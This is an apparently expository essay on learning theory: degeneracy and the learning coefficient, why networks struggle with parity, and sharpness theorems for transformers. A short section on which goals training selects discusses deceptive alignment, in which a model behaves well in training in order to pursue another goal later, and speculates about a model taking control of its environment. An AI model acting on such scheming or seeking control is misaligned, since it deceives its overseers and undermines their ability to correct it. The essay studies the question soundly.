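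In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu dispute that backups switch on at all. They studied how four language models judge whether statements are true. They gradually turned down and then reversed the signal from the few neurons that carry most of the verdict, rather than deleting those neurons. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these were counterweights, which push against the main signal in the intact model. When the signal weakens, the counterweights push back less, which looks like repair. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

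The two accounts can fit the same data. Suppose a head always adds 1 to the correct answer but also subtracts 1 while the main signal is present. Like a dormant backup, it appears to do nothing in the intact model and contributes 1 once the signal is gone. Measurements with the signal fully present and fully absent cannot show whether the head's contribution changes linearly with the signal or switches on abruptly, so Ahmad and colleagues used intermediate signal levels.

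If a counterweight cancels half of any change in the main signal, the loss rises a quarter as fast but is still quadratic, so λ stays the same even though the solution is less sharp. Only a mechanism that removes the first-order effect entirely would lower λ, as error correction does in Murfet's example. None of these experiments measured λ, which concerns very small changes to the weights, whereas deleting a head is a very large change. A more direct test would make small changes to the main heads' weights and check whether the loss rises as the second or the fourth power of the change, both with the backups free to respond and with their outputs frozen.

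### Which goals training selects

Murfet's interest in the question comes partly from AI safety. *Simple versus Short* says that a better understanding of what training favours might help estimate the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. One argument for expecting deceptive alignment is that training favours simple models, and that very simple goals could motivate such behaviour.

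Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates three meanings of "simple" in this argument. Re-writing simplicity is the length of the code needed to write a network's algorithm in a language such as Python, and is close to K. Parameter simplicity is how few parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Trivial simplicity means higher prior probability, so it cannot explain why anything is probable.

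The 120-symbol program is less simple than the 100-symbol one in the re-writing sense. Whether it is also less simple in the parameter sense depends on how one counts parameters, which Carlsmith leaves open. The longer program uses more symbols, but its effective number of parameters, 2λ, is at most 70, compared with 100 for the shorter program. So even for an ideal Bayesian learner, showing that a short program can express a goal is not enough to show that the goal is likely.

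Carlsmith finds the parameter version the most convincing, because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks. But he thinks the differences between goals are probably small. A model that already understands honesty and reward can make either one a goal just by pointing to that concept. By his rough estimate, choosing among 2⁵⁰ concepts takes about 50 parameters out of a trillion. Differences in robustness to error could outweigh such a small saving, although nobody has measured them for goals. *Simple versus Short* speculates that a model trained by trial and error might gain a kind of error correction by taking control of its environment, which would let it use a simpler policy.

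## Parity in fully connected networks

Murfet's 120-symbol program shows that a longer program can be more degenerate than a shorter one. Parity shows the opposite mismatch, because its program is very short but networks handle it badly. We should separate the claim that the weights that compute parity have little degeneracy from the claim that training has trouble reaching them. We can check the first by counting directions in weight space. The second rests on theorems about gradients and on training experiments.

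### A network that counts ones

Take a fully connected network with n input bits, one hidden layer of n tanh units and one output, which should be +1 for an even number of ones and −1 for an odd number. In a simple solution, every incoming weight has the same value w, so each hidden unit responds only to s, the number of ones:

f(x) = c + a₁·tanh(ws + b₁) + … + aₙ·tanh(ws + bₙ)

The biases b₁, …, bₙ make the units switch at different values of s. The first unit switches when the number of ones in the input goes from zero to one, the second when it goes from one to two, and so on. The outgoing weights alternate in sign, so each switch reverses the effect of the one before it.

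This network can match parity exactly. With u = e^(2ws), f is a polynomial in u of degree at most n, divided by a product that is always positive. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most n has at most n roots, so f cannot be zero at all n + 1 values of s unless c and all the a's are zero. The n + 1 equations for c, a₁, …, aₙ therefore have exactly one solution for parity or any other target function of s. Parity changes sign n times, so the polynomial must have degree n, and the solution uses all n units.

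The network has n² incoming weights, n biases, n outgoing weights and the output bias c, which makes (n + 1)² parameters in total, or 49 for n = 6.

### Counting the directions that change the output

We bound λ at this solution by counting the independent ways a small change to the weights can alter the output on bit strings to first order. Every small weight change is a mixture of two kinds.

Changes of the first kind adjust either c, an outgoing weight, or a bias, or they shift all of one unit's incoming weights by the same amount. These changes treat all the bits alike, so their effect on the output depends only on s. Since s takes n + 1 values, at most n + 1 of these effects are independent.

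Changes of the second kind shift a unit's incoming weights by amounts v₁, …, vₙ that add up to zero. The output then changes by g(s)·(v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ), where g(s) is the unit's outgoing weight times the slope of its tanh at s. There are n − 1 independent choices of the v's. The sum in parentheses is zero when the inputs are all zeros or all ones, because the v's add up to zero. So g matters only at the counts of ones from 1 to n − 1, and the n units have at most n − 1 independent functions g on those counts. Changes of the second kind therefore have at most (n − 1)² independent effects.

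The total is at most (n + 1) + (n − 1)² = n² − n + 2, which is 32 of the 49 directions for n = 6. The counting network reaches this bound whenever its n biases are all different. The polynomial argument shows that the first kind gives all n + 1 effects. For the second kind, Carl Borchardt's determinant identity from the 1850s shows that any n − 1 of the units have independent g's.

Near the solution, we can choose coordinates in which the loss is a sum of 32 squares plus a remainder that involves only the other 17 coordinates. The two parts share no coordinates, so their λ's add. The squares contribute 16 and the remainder contributes at least 0, so λ is at least 16.

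The other 17 directions add at most 5/4 to λ, so λ is between 16 and 17.25. Twelve of them are perfectly flat, because each unit's slope and bias can change slightly while the outgoing weights adjust to keep the function the same. In the other five, the first-order effects of different units cancel, so the loss rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance moved, and each adds at most 1/4.

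A constant function in the same network has λ of at most 3.5. Setting the output bias to the right value and the six outgoing weights to zero leaves the 42 parameters that feed the hidden units free. The counting solution for parity is thus far less degenerate than a constant, although both functions have short programs. Parity may have more degenerate solutions, for example ones that use fewer hidden units, with unequal steepness.

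### Parity and functions with longer programs

With six bits, the programs are too short to compare reliably, so the table uses a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 1,002,001 weights. Each function has a solution that uses the same kind of counting. For the parity of 100 chosen bits, 100 units count the ones among those bits and the other 900 are idle.

| Function of 1,000 bits | Extra program length compared with full parity | First-order directions | λ at this solution |
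|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | none | 1,001 | 500.5 |
| Parity of 100 randomly chosen bits | about 464 bits | 100,802 | 50,401 to 50,426 |
| Parity of all the bits | – | 999,002 | 499,501 to 499,751 |
| Random function of the number of ones | about 1,000 bits | 999,002 | 499,501 to 499,751 |

A program for a random function of the number of ones needs a table of 1,001 answers, one for each count, while a program for parity needs only a rule. The number of directions is the same for both functions because it depends on how the units read the bits, not on the pattern of answers, so the thousand extra bits of program do not affect λ.

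The random function may have more degenerate solutions than the table suggests. It switches between +1 and −1 only about half as often as parity does, and a network can approximate it very closely with one steep unit per switch. That could leave about 500 units unused, which would roughly halve λ.

The parity of 100 chosen bits takes a longer program than full parity, because the program has to list the chosen bits, but the λ of its network solution is about a tenth as large. This compares only two particular solutions, but the reason for the gap is general. The rule that all the bits are treated alike has to appear only once in a program, while a fully connected network stores it separately in every incoming weight of every active unit. For full parity that is a million weights, and nearly all of them have to be right. A network that reuses the same few weights for each bit would not need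 to store the rule so many times.

### Fukumizu's theorem and continuous inputs

An older theorem might suggest that the counting network isn't degenerate at all. It concerns the Fisher information matrix, whose rank is the number of independent directions that change the output to first order. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, considers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which are tanh units up to a rescaling. The matrix is singular, meaning that its rank is below the number of weights, if and only if at least one of these holds:

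1. A unit's incoming weights are all zero, so its output is constant.
2. A unit's outgoing weights are all zero, so it is idle.
3. Two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones, so they can merge.

The full proof appeared in 1996. It starts from a combination of the first-order effects that is zero for every input, and follows that combination along a straight line of inputs. If the position on the line is allowed to be a complex number, each unit's sigmoid becomes infinite at certain positions. When no two units can merge, these positions differ from unit to unit, so no unit can cancel another's infinities. Every coefficient in the combination must therefore be zero.

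None of the three conditions holds for the counting network, so its matrix would have full rank and λ would be 49/2 = 24.5 if the inputs had a continuous density that was positive everywhere, as the theorem assumes. On bit strings, a combination of effects has to vanish at only 64 points, a much weaker requirement than vanishing along a whole line. For n = 2, the network has nine weights but only four possible inputs, so the rank is at most 4. For n = 6, the rank is 17 below full, although no unit is idle or duplicated.

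The degeneracy of the counting network therefore depends on the data as well as the function and architecture. Kurumadani likewise works with continuous inputs, and points out that discrete inputs and symmetric weight settings, both of which the counting network has, need separate treatment.

At some singular points, λ does not fall. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* studies networks with polynomial activation functions, at points where the set of computable functions is singular although no part of the network is redundant. At the points it covers, λ is still half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetries, although one would expect it to be lower. The multiplicity is 1.

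### Why gradients reveal so little about the relevant bits

The second claim, about training, usually concerns labels that are the parity of an unknown subset of d input bits. The subset is easy to find if the labels have no errors, because each example gives an equation. For instance, if the string 101 has an odd label, the subset contains exactly one of bits 1 and 3. Slightly more than d random examples usually give enough equations to determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations by adding and subtracting them, also works modulo 2.

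Gradient descent learns much less from the same examples because it averages over them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove that the averages contain almost no information about the subset. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. For a loss such as squared error, the gradient depends on the target only through the target's correlation with a fixed function, the derivative of the network's output. If this derivative has an average square of G², its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most G², so the squared correlation with a typical parity is at most G²/2^d.

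With d = 30, the signal is typically at most G/32,768 in size. Sampling noise hides a signal that small unless the gradient averages over something like a billion examples. The bound does not depend on the architecture, so it also applies to wider or deeper networks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on random parities. The networks did worse as d grew, and at around d = 30 they made no visible progress beyond chance.

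The argument is part of a broader theory, the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns developed in the 1990s. In this model, a learner can ask for approximate averages over examples but never sees individual ones. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the gap for the parity of k bits out of n. About k log n examples contain enough information to identify the subset, but a learner restricted to noisy averages needs on the order of n^k queries. For three bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible subsets, so specifying one takes about 14 bits of information, while n^k is 125,000.

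Gaussian elimination also fails if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k. If so, part of the difficulty of sparse parity comes from the problem itself and not from gradient descent.

### Parity on all the bits

None of this explains why networks struggle to learn the parity of all d bits, where there is no subset to find. Because the target is always the same function, a statistical query learner can output it without making any queries. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remarked that the difficulty comes from the random choice of subset, and that a suitable recurrent network can learn full parity.

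For fully connected networks, Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that a fixed parity is also hard to learn. They first show that a network with d + 1 ReLU units, all with the same incoming weights but different biases, can compute full parity with weights of modest size. This is essentially the counting network again. They then train from Gaussian starting weights by perturbed gradient descent, which adds Gaussian noise to each step. Unless the number of steps or some other quantity is exponentially large in d, the loss stays exponentially close to that of a network that outputs zero.

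Their proof is based on what a hidden unit contributes to the gradient. For a unit with random Gaussian weights, the squared correlation between parity and the unit's on-off state averages less than 6·e^(−d/4). For a unit that weights all the bits equally, the correlation shrinks only as a power of d. So the gradient is informative near the counting solution but nearly zero almost everywhere else, and the noisy steps amount to a random walk that is very unlikely to find the informative region.

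The theorem's constants are too large to explain failures at 30 bits. With noise of variance 1, a million steps and as many hidden units as bits, its conditions hold only above about 2,200 bits. The theorem also assumes a loss that rewards correlation with the target. The corresponding result for squared error covers only a single ReLU unit, and the case of ordinary stochastic gradient descent remains open. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parity is hard to learn for a very broad class of architectures.

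Some restriction on the architecture is unavoidable. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon show in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that stochastic gradient descent on small batches can learn parities in polynomial time with a network and starting weights designed for the purpose. The network in effect runs another algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, while it trains. Gradient descent with a small amount of noise cannot learn parities in polynomial time.

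### Starting weights and easier examples

A much less contrived choice of starting weights can also make full parity easy to learn. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with the correlation loss, a two-layer ReLU network of polynomial size learns full parity perfectly in a polynomial number of steps if its starting weights are randomly +1 or −1. With the same loss but Gaussian starting weights, the accuracy of noisy gradient descent stays at chance for any polynomial number of steps.

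The reason is easiest to see if the input bits are also +1 or −1, so that parity is their product. Let a hidden unit have weights w₁, …, w_d, each +1 or −1, and let yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. The unit's input is the sum of the y's, which determines how many of them are −1 and hence their product. That product equals the parity of the x's, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. Each hidden unit's input therefore determines the parity before training begins, and training only has to find the outgoing weights. Abbe and colleagues prove that, with suitable biases, one step of gradient descent on those weights is enough, given on the order of d⁴ ReLU units or d² units whose output has an upper limit.

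Adding small random noise to the starting weights, with size proportional to 1/d, does not prevent learning. For noise of a large enough constant size, Abbe and colleagues prove that the gradients on the hidden weights become exponentially uninformative, and they expect learning to fail. The architecture and the parity solutions are the same in both cases, so λ at those solutions cannot explain the difference.

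Training can also start with easier examples. Abbe and colleagues mention earlier work in which such a curriculum helped networks learn parities. Biased bits could provide these easier examples. Suppose the bits are +1 or −1 with an average of μ, and the label is the product of k of them. The covariance between a bit and the label is μ^(k−1)·(1 − μ²) if the bit is one of those k, and zero otherwise. For k = 20 and μ = 0.9, the covariance for a relevant bit is 0.026, which a few thousand examples are enough to detect. With unbiased bits, it is zero for every bit. A curriculum can therefore use biased strings to reveal the relevant bits and then move on to uniform strings.

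### Sparse parity

Ordinary training succeeds when the subset is small. Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of k bits out of n, where k was 2, 3 or 4 and n was 10, 20 or 30. They used 15 configurations, most with fully connected networks with one hidden layer, along with several loss functions, kinds of starting weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly like n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the best possible for a learner that relies on noisy averages. The growth was steeper for larger n.

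Barak and colleagues present strong evidence that the networks do not find the subset by luck, even though the training curves stay flat for a long time and then improve suddenly. A random search would succeed most often at the beginning, but none of a million runs finished early. Convergence times depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw. Making a network wider eventually stopped helping, whereas it would speed up a random search in proportion to the width.

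They trace the progress to small differences in the gradient. A ReLU unit that starts with all its weights equal to 1 is on when most of the bits are +1. The gradient for bit i is the correlation between this on-off state and the product of the label and xᵢ. If bit i is relevant, xᵢ appears twice in the product and cancels, which leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. The on-off state is a majority function, which is more strongly correlated with the smaller parity, so relevant bits have a larger gradient. The difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), and about n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it. The weights of the relevant bits keep growing while the accuracy curve is still flat.

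When trained repeatedly on a smaller set of examples, the same networks sometimes grokked, learning the rule long after they had memorised the examples. Sparse parity has since become a common test for methods meant to shorten this delay. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50, for which the number of possible subsets ranges from about 80,000 to 230,000.

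A more recent theoretical paper, *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), shows that a single round of gradient information can identify any parity of k bits in two ways. Fairly rough gradients are enough if the network has k hidden units for every possible set of k − 1 bits, which comes to 3,675 units for three bits out of 50. A single unit that takes all the bits as input is also enough if the gradient is precise enough to show the small difference between relevant and irrelevant bits.

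Parity can also be hard to learn when there are no bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine the input bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. When such a network learns the parity of all n input bits, its loss has no bad local minima of a certain balanced kind. But there is a half-learned state where, along every descending path, the loss at first falls no faster than roughly the n/2-th power of the distance travelled, which is the 50th power for 100 bits. This extreme flatness slows training, and it occurs at a state that has not learned parity.

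### Bayesian learning and gradient descent on parity

A Bayesian learner can learn parity without a path to the solution, as long as the prior gives enough probability to the weights around it. For the counting network with 30 bits and 961 weights, and labels of ±1 with Gaussian noise of variance 1, λ is at most 443.25 at the parity solution. It is at most 15.5 for a constant function, whose loss is half a nat higher per example. If we use these bounds as the values of λ and ignore constants, parity has the lower free energy after about 7,650 examples, out of more than a billion possible strings.

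The constants could raise this number considerably, but we can bound the increase. In Shoshani and Shamir's solution for 30 bits, the squared weights sum to at most 972,000. A standard Gaussian prior penalises that by at most 486,000 nats, which parity's better fit would offset after roughly a million examples. In general, the number grows like a power of n rather than like 2ⁿ. A Bayesian learner's total prediction loss also cannot exceed the free energy of any one region, so the learner must eventually predict parity well, whatever other functions compete with it.

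The gradient-trained networks of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made no progress at about the same size. Adding noise to imitate a Bayesian sampler may not help. Shoshani and Shamir point out that perturbed gradient descent is also called gradient Langevin dynamics, a standard way to sample approximately from a posterior. Their theorem uses a different loss from the Bayesian calculation, but it shows how such a sampler can run for an exponentially long time without finding the region that matters. Skalse's view that gradient descent is close to Bayesian sampling therefore looks doubtful for large parities.

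Dmitry Vaintrob makes a similar argument against the idea that training a network approximates Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that gives shorter programs more weight. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Lucius and Kaarel, he says that gradient descent provably cannot learn the most efficient solution to parity. A network might still learn parity through a richer task, but it would then reach a less degenerate solution with the same outputs. Vaintrob concludes that training favours efficient solutions only among those close to what the network has already learned.

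Kaarel goes further and regards Bayesian conditioning and gradient descent as basically different learning algorithms. Kaarel also doubts that Bayesian conditioning always generalises well. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, it seems to reduce to a fixed weighting of parities by size, though Kaarel says the calculation behind this is loosely worked out. The estimate of a million examples assumes a particular finite width, so it does not apply in that limit.

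For sparse parity, the prior errs in the other direction, giving little weight to functions that gradient descent can learn. Barak and colleagues note that a random network's chance of correlating noticeably with a given sparse parity is exponentially small in n. Drawing random networks until one fits would therefore take time exponential in n, whereas gradient descent needs a number of steps polynomial in n when k is fixed.

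Nobody seems to have published a measurement of λ for a network that computes parity. The method of Lau and colleagues starts from a known solution, so it would work without training the network first. For the six-bit counting network, with all 64 strings equally likely, the estimate should fall between 16 and 17.25.

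## Parity and other sensitive functions in transformers

Transformers also have trouble learning parity, and Hahn and Rofin (2024) give part of the explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They prove that a transformer that computes parity on long strings must be at an extremely sharp minimum, where a tiny change to the weights ruins the solution. Their argument starts from how strongly a function's output depends on single input bits.

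### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function on a given string is the number of single-bit flips that change the function's output. Every flip changes parity, so parity has sensitivity n on every string of n bits, the highest possible value. The function FIRST, which returns the first bit, always has sensitivity 1. Majority returns 1 if the string has more 1s than 0s, so a flip can change its output only when the two counts are nearly equal. With 101 bits, about 16% of strings contain 50 or 51 ones, and each of these has sensitivity 51. The rest have sensitivity 0.

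| Function of 101 bits | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | none |
| Majority | about 8 | 84% |
| FIRST | 1 | none |
| Typical random function | about 50.5 | about one string in all |

Parity, majority and FIRST all have programs a line or two long, unlike a typical random function. A learner that prefers short programs would therefore choose any of the three over a random function. A learner that prefers low average sensitivity would also choose majority or FIRST over a random function, but it would rank parity below the random function.

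### How attention dilutes a single bit

A transformer processes all the positions of a string in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of the information at all positions, with weights proportional to the exponentials of the attention scores. If the scores lie between −2 and 2, no position can get a weight above e⁴/n, or about 55/n, which is about 0.55% for a string of 10,000 bits. Hahn and Rofin recall from earlier work that adding layers does not remove this limit on the influence of a single position. In a transformer without layer normalisation, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n, whereas computing parity requires a single flip to move the output from +1 to −1.

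Layer normalisation can amplify the small difference. It takes the numbers stored at a position, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. In practice it adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, which prevents division by zero. Suppose a position stores two numbers, h and −h, and h is 0.0001 or −0.0001 depending on one input bit. With ε = 0, layer normalisation turns them into 1 and −1, or into −1 and 1, so the bit now has a large effect.

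The amplification is sensitive to small changes in the weights. If a change adds 0.001 to the first number, that number is larger than the second for either value of the bit. Layer normalisation then gives 1 and −1 in both cases, so its output no longer depends on the bit.

In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak used layer normalisation to build a two-layer transformer that computes parity. They could not find such a solution by training, and small changes to one of its parameters raised the loss sharply. Hahn and Rofin show that every transformer has a similar trade-off. They define the blowup as the product of all the layers' amplification factors. Ignoring logarithms, the average squared blowup times a factor that grows with the size of the weights must be at least roughly the average sensitivity divided by √n, where n is the string length. This lower bound does not grow with n for majority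 or FIRST, but for parity it grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings require larger weights or more amplification.

### The sharpness theorem

Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness by changing all the weights together by a random vector of length ρ. Let S(ρ, n) be the average squared change in the output, taken over these random changes and over all strings of length n. For a transformer with outputs of ±1 that is more than 12 times as wide as it is deep, they prove that

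lim (ρ → 0) lim inf (n → ∞) S(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf (n → ∞) (average sensitivity)/n − δ

where the width is the count of numbers stored at each position, the depth is the number of layers, and δ shrinks exponentially as the width grows. For parity, the average sensitivity divided by n is 1, so the bound is close to 1 in a wide network. A network that always outputs 0 also has a mean squared error of 1 on parity. However small the change to the weights, then, on long enough strings the changed network does no better on average than one that ignores its input. For majority and FIRST, the average sensitivity divided by n goes to zero, and the theorem gives no useful bound.

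The order of the limits matters. The strings grow first, for a fixed change to the weights, and only then does the change shrink. The learning coefficient λ involves the opposite procedure, since it fixes the data distribution, including the length of the strings, and lets the tolerance on the loss go to zero. Consider two losses for a single weight w:

1 − exp(−n²w²) and 1 − exp(−n²w⁴)

For any nonzero w, both losses approach 1 as n grows, so both solutions become infinitely sharp in the theorem's sense. But at every fixed n, the first loss behaves like w² near w = 0 and has λ = 1/2, while the second behaves like w⁴ and has λ = 1/4. The theorem shows that parity solutions become sharp as strings get longer, but it doesn't determine how degenerate they are at any particular length.

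This holds even though parity has a short program, including in a language suited to transformers. Hahn and Rofin prove that parity has a simple representation in RASP, a small programming language designed to describe what transformers compute. They conclude that studies of what transformers can express do not explain what transformers learn.

### Measuring sharpness in trained transformers

To test the prediction, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, FIRST and the average of the bits. They used string lengths from 4 to 30, with ten runs for each function and length, and measured sharpness by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights. The sharpness of the parity solutions rose steadily with length, while for the other three functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, so these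 measurements describe the solutions that training found, not how often training failed.

They also followed 39 converged runs on parity with 25 bits. Sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, which fits the idea that training has to hit a narrow minimum. It later declined but levelled off well above zero. The blowup also rose a little when the network learned parity. Weight decay then steadily shrank the weights, and the blowup grew exponentially to compensate, as the trade-off predicts.

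Hahn and Rofin also tested whether low sensitivity affects how transformers generalise. They drew random functions of ten bits, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and used it to label all of them. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially when the training set was small. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on the full tables of the original and completed functions, and found less sharp solutions for the completed ones. This supports the link between sharpness and sensitivity, but it cannot separate sensitivity from program length, because a typical random function is both sensitive and hard to describe. Parity can separate them because it is sensitive but easy to describe.

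### Almost every transformer ignores single flips on some strings

A high average sensitivity is not the only obstacle. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, instead count the strings on which no flip matters. They draw the weights of a transformer with L layers and width D at random from a bounded region, and prove that with probability 1 it has at least

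n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 once n is large enough. Parity has no such strings, and neither does FIRST or the parity of a fixed number of chosen bits. The weights that compute any of these functions at every length therefore have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume at all.

The proof, which allows ε = 0, works as follows:

1. Layer normalisation amplifies strongly only if the D numbers at a position are almost equal. That imposes D − 1 conditions, so the probability that their standard deviation is below a small η is at most proportional to η^(D−1).
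2. Choose η slightly above n^(−1/(2L)). Unless this improbable event occurs, each layer amplifies by less than about n^(1/(2L)), and all L layers together by less than √n.
3. The effect of one flip is at most a constant times 1/n times two such blowups, one for the original string and one for the flipped string. The product goes to zero as n grows.
4. The failure probabilities are small enough to add up over polynomially many strings and over all large lengths.

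The last step requires the network to answer with a fixed margin, meaning that its output is at least ξ for one answer and at most −ξ for the other, with the same ξ at every length. Once a flip changes the output by less than 2ξ, it can no longer change the answer.

For a transformer the size of LLaMA 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the exponent in the bound is about 59. Since n⁵⁹ is larger than 2ⁿ, the total number of n-bit strings, until n reaches about 535, the theorem cannot take effect before then. It may take effect much later, because the theorem does not give the length at which "large enough" begins. Greater width raises the exponent but also postpones this point. In a network with two layers and a width of 1,024, the bound exceeds the number of strings up to about 2,900 bits.

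If ε is positive, as it is in practice, Kövér and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion that a transformer can compute a function at every length with a fixed margin only if the function is constant for all long strings. This limit can again take effect only at enormous lengths. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, one layer can amplify by a factor of about 316, and two layers by about 100,000. Because the bound on the effect of flipping one bit contains the square of this factor, it does not meaningfully limit a two-layer network until strings reach roughly ten billion bits.

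### FIRST, majority and fixed lengths

Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 100 bits, with 10,000 examples for each function. Every network trained on FIRST or majority learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity did not. The theorem puts FIRST in the same class as parity, although transformers learn FIRST easily and fail to learn parity. They point out that this is not a contradiction, because their results hold only for sufficiently long strings.

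FIRST is probably easy at moderate lengths because the required difference in attention scores grows slowly. To give the first bit 90% of the attention, its score has to be 6.8 higher than the others among 100 positions and 11.4 higher among 10,000. No fixed weights can maintain 90% at every length, but the required difference grows only as the logarithm of the length, so moderate weights are enough for any string a network is likely to be given.

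Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute majority do have positive volume, since majority has exponentially many strings of sensitivity 0. A lemma in their proof seems to rule this out. The lemma applies to any string chosen in advance, so we can choose 0101…01 at every even length. If the network is more than about six times as wide as it is deep, for almost every setting of the weights, flipping a bit of this string has too little effect to change the answer once the string is long enough. But majority must change its answer when any 0 in the string becomes a 1.

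Majority can be treated as a threshold on the proportion of 1s. To separate 50 ones from 51 in a string of 101 bits, the threshold must be correct to within half a percentage point, and in a string of about a million bits, to within half a millionth. Any fixed error in the threshold is too large for long enough strings. The argument from the lemma also applies to every other function that still depends on its input at arbitrarily large lengths. Measure zero at all lengths therefore doesn't explain why parity is harder than majority or FIRST, though the sharpness theorem does distinguish parity from those two.

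At a fixed input length, the set of weights that solve parity normally has positive volume, as with other networks that give yes-or-no answers. Kövér and colleagues argue that a Bayesian posterior assigns zero probability to sets of measure zero in the prior. This is correct for weights that work at every length, but the training strings have a maximum length, and the posterior can favour weights that work up to that length.

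The lemma also puts a lower bound on how fast the volume shrinks. For a transformer the size of LLaMA 7B, the share of the weights that compute parity on n bits is at most roughly n^(−62), times an unknown constant. Every doubling of the length therefore adds about 62 bits to the minimum needed to locate those weights, but only about one bit to a program for parity at that length, which has to include n. The same bound holds for FIRST, whose program does not need n. Both functions show that a short program does not guarantee a large share of the weights, so this half of Levin's theorem does not carry over to transformers.

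### Parity without layer normalisation

Amplification can also come from sources other than layer normalisation. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) build a four-layer transformer without layer normalisation that computes parity at every input length. It first splits the string into groups so that 1s make up only a small part of each group. For each group, it gives the highest attention score to the position whose number equals the count of 1s. If the group contains 14 ones, for example, attention concentrates on position 14. That position also records whether its number is even, so reading it gives the group's parity. The last layer then combines the results from all the groups.

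For this to work, the correct position must stand out clearly, even though the network receives the count of 1s only through averages. The construction uses positional encodings, the numbers that mark each bit's position in a transformer, and makes them grow roughly as the tenth power of the position. At position 100 they reach about 10²⁰, while ordinary 64-bit numbers have a precision of about 16 digits. Hahn and Rofin's bound contains a factor that increases with the size of the encodings, and Kövér and colleagues treat that size as a constant, so neither result rules out the construction. Kozachinskiy and colleagues do not train it, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce it because the encodings are so large.

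They also prove that one layer is not enough to compute parity at every input length. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows at most like √n times a power of log n, however large its weights are, whereas that of parity is n. The set of one-layer solutions that compute parity at every length is therefore empty, as is the set of perceptron solutions for exclusive-or. One layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity also grows like √n, close to the limit.

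### Writing out the steps

Parity becomes much easier if a transformer can output intermediate results. It can output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, reading its earlier outputs as it goes. Each new output depends on only two bits, the previous output and the next input bit. Its sensitivity is therefore 2 regardless of the string's length, so the sharpness theorem no longer gives a useful bound.

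Hahn and Rofin prove more generally that if a transformer simulates any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, by writing out the states, each step has bounded sensitivity. They then trained a transformer to compute parity this way. Its sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits and rose little with length. The theorem of Kövér and colleagues would still give measure zero for a single step, because the parity of two bits has no strings of sensitivity 0. Here too, the sharpness theorem matches what transformers learn but the measure-zero result does not.

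Low sharpness alone does not prove that training will succeed. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) point out that Hahn and Rofin did not prove that writing out the steps makes parity easy to learn, and they try to fill this gap. They write a function as a weighted sum of ω parities, each on d bits, and build a transformer that computes it. The total curvature of the loss at their solution is at most a constant times ωd³, so the bound is 1,000 times higher for parity on 20 bits than on two. The bound grows only polynomially with d, partly because they let the network get wider as d increases.

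They then consider an idealised learner that fits the training data perfectly and finds a solution at least as flat as their hand-built one, with weights at least as small. For this learner, their bound on the error for parity grows exponentially with the length of the string if the network answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out each step. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not show that the one-pass learner must do badly. Nor do they show that ordinary training behaves like the idealised learner, although in their experiments the trained networks were about a hundred times less sharp than the hand-built ones. Those experiments used 20-bit strings, and the largest parities in the sums that the networks learned had five bits.

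The content of the written steps matters once a network has learned to rely on them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a finite group and to write down the product so far after each element. Parity is the simplest such problem, with a group of two elements. The networks solved every length tested, but when the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to chance on every group.

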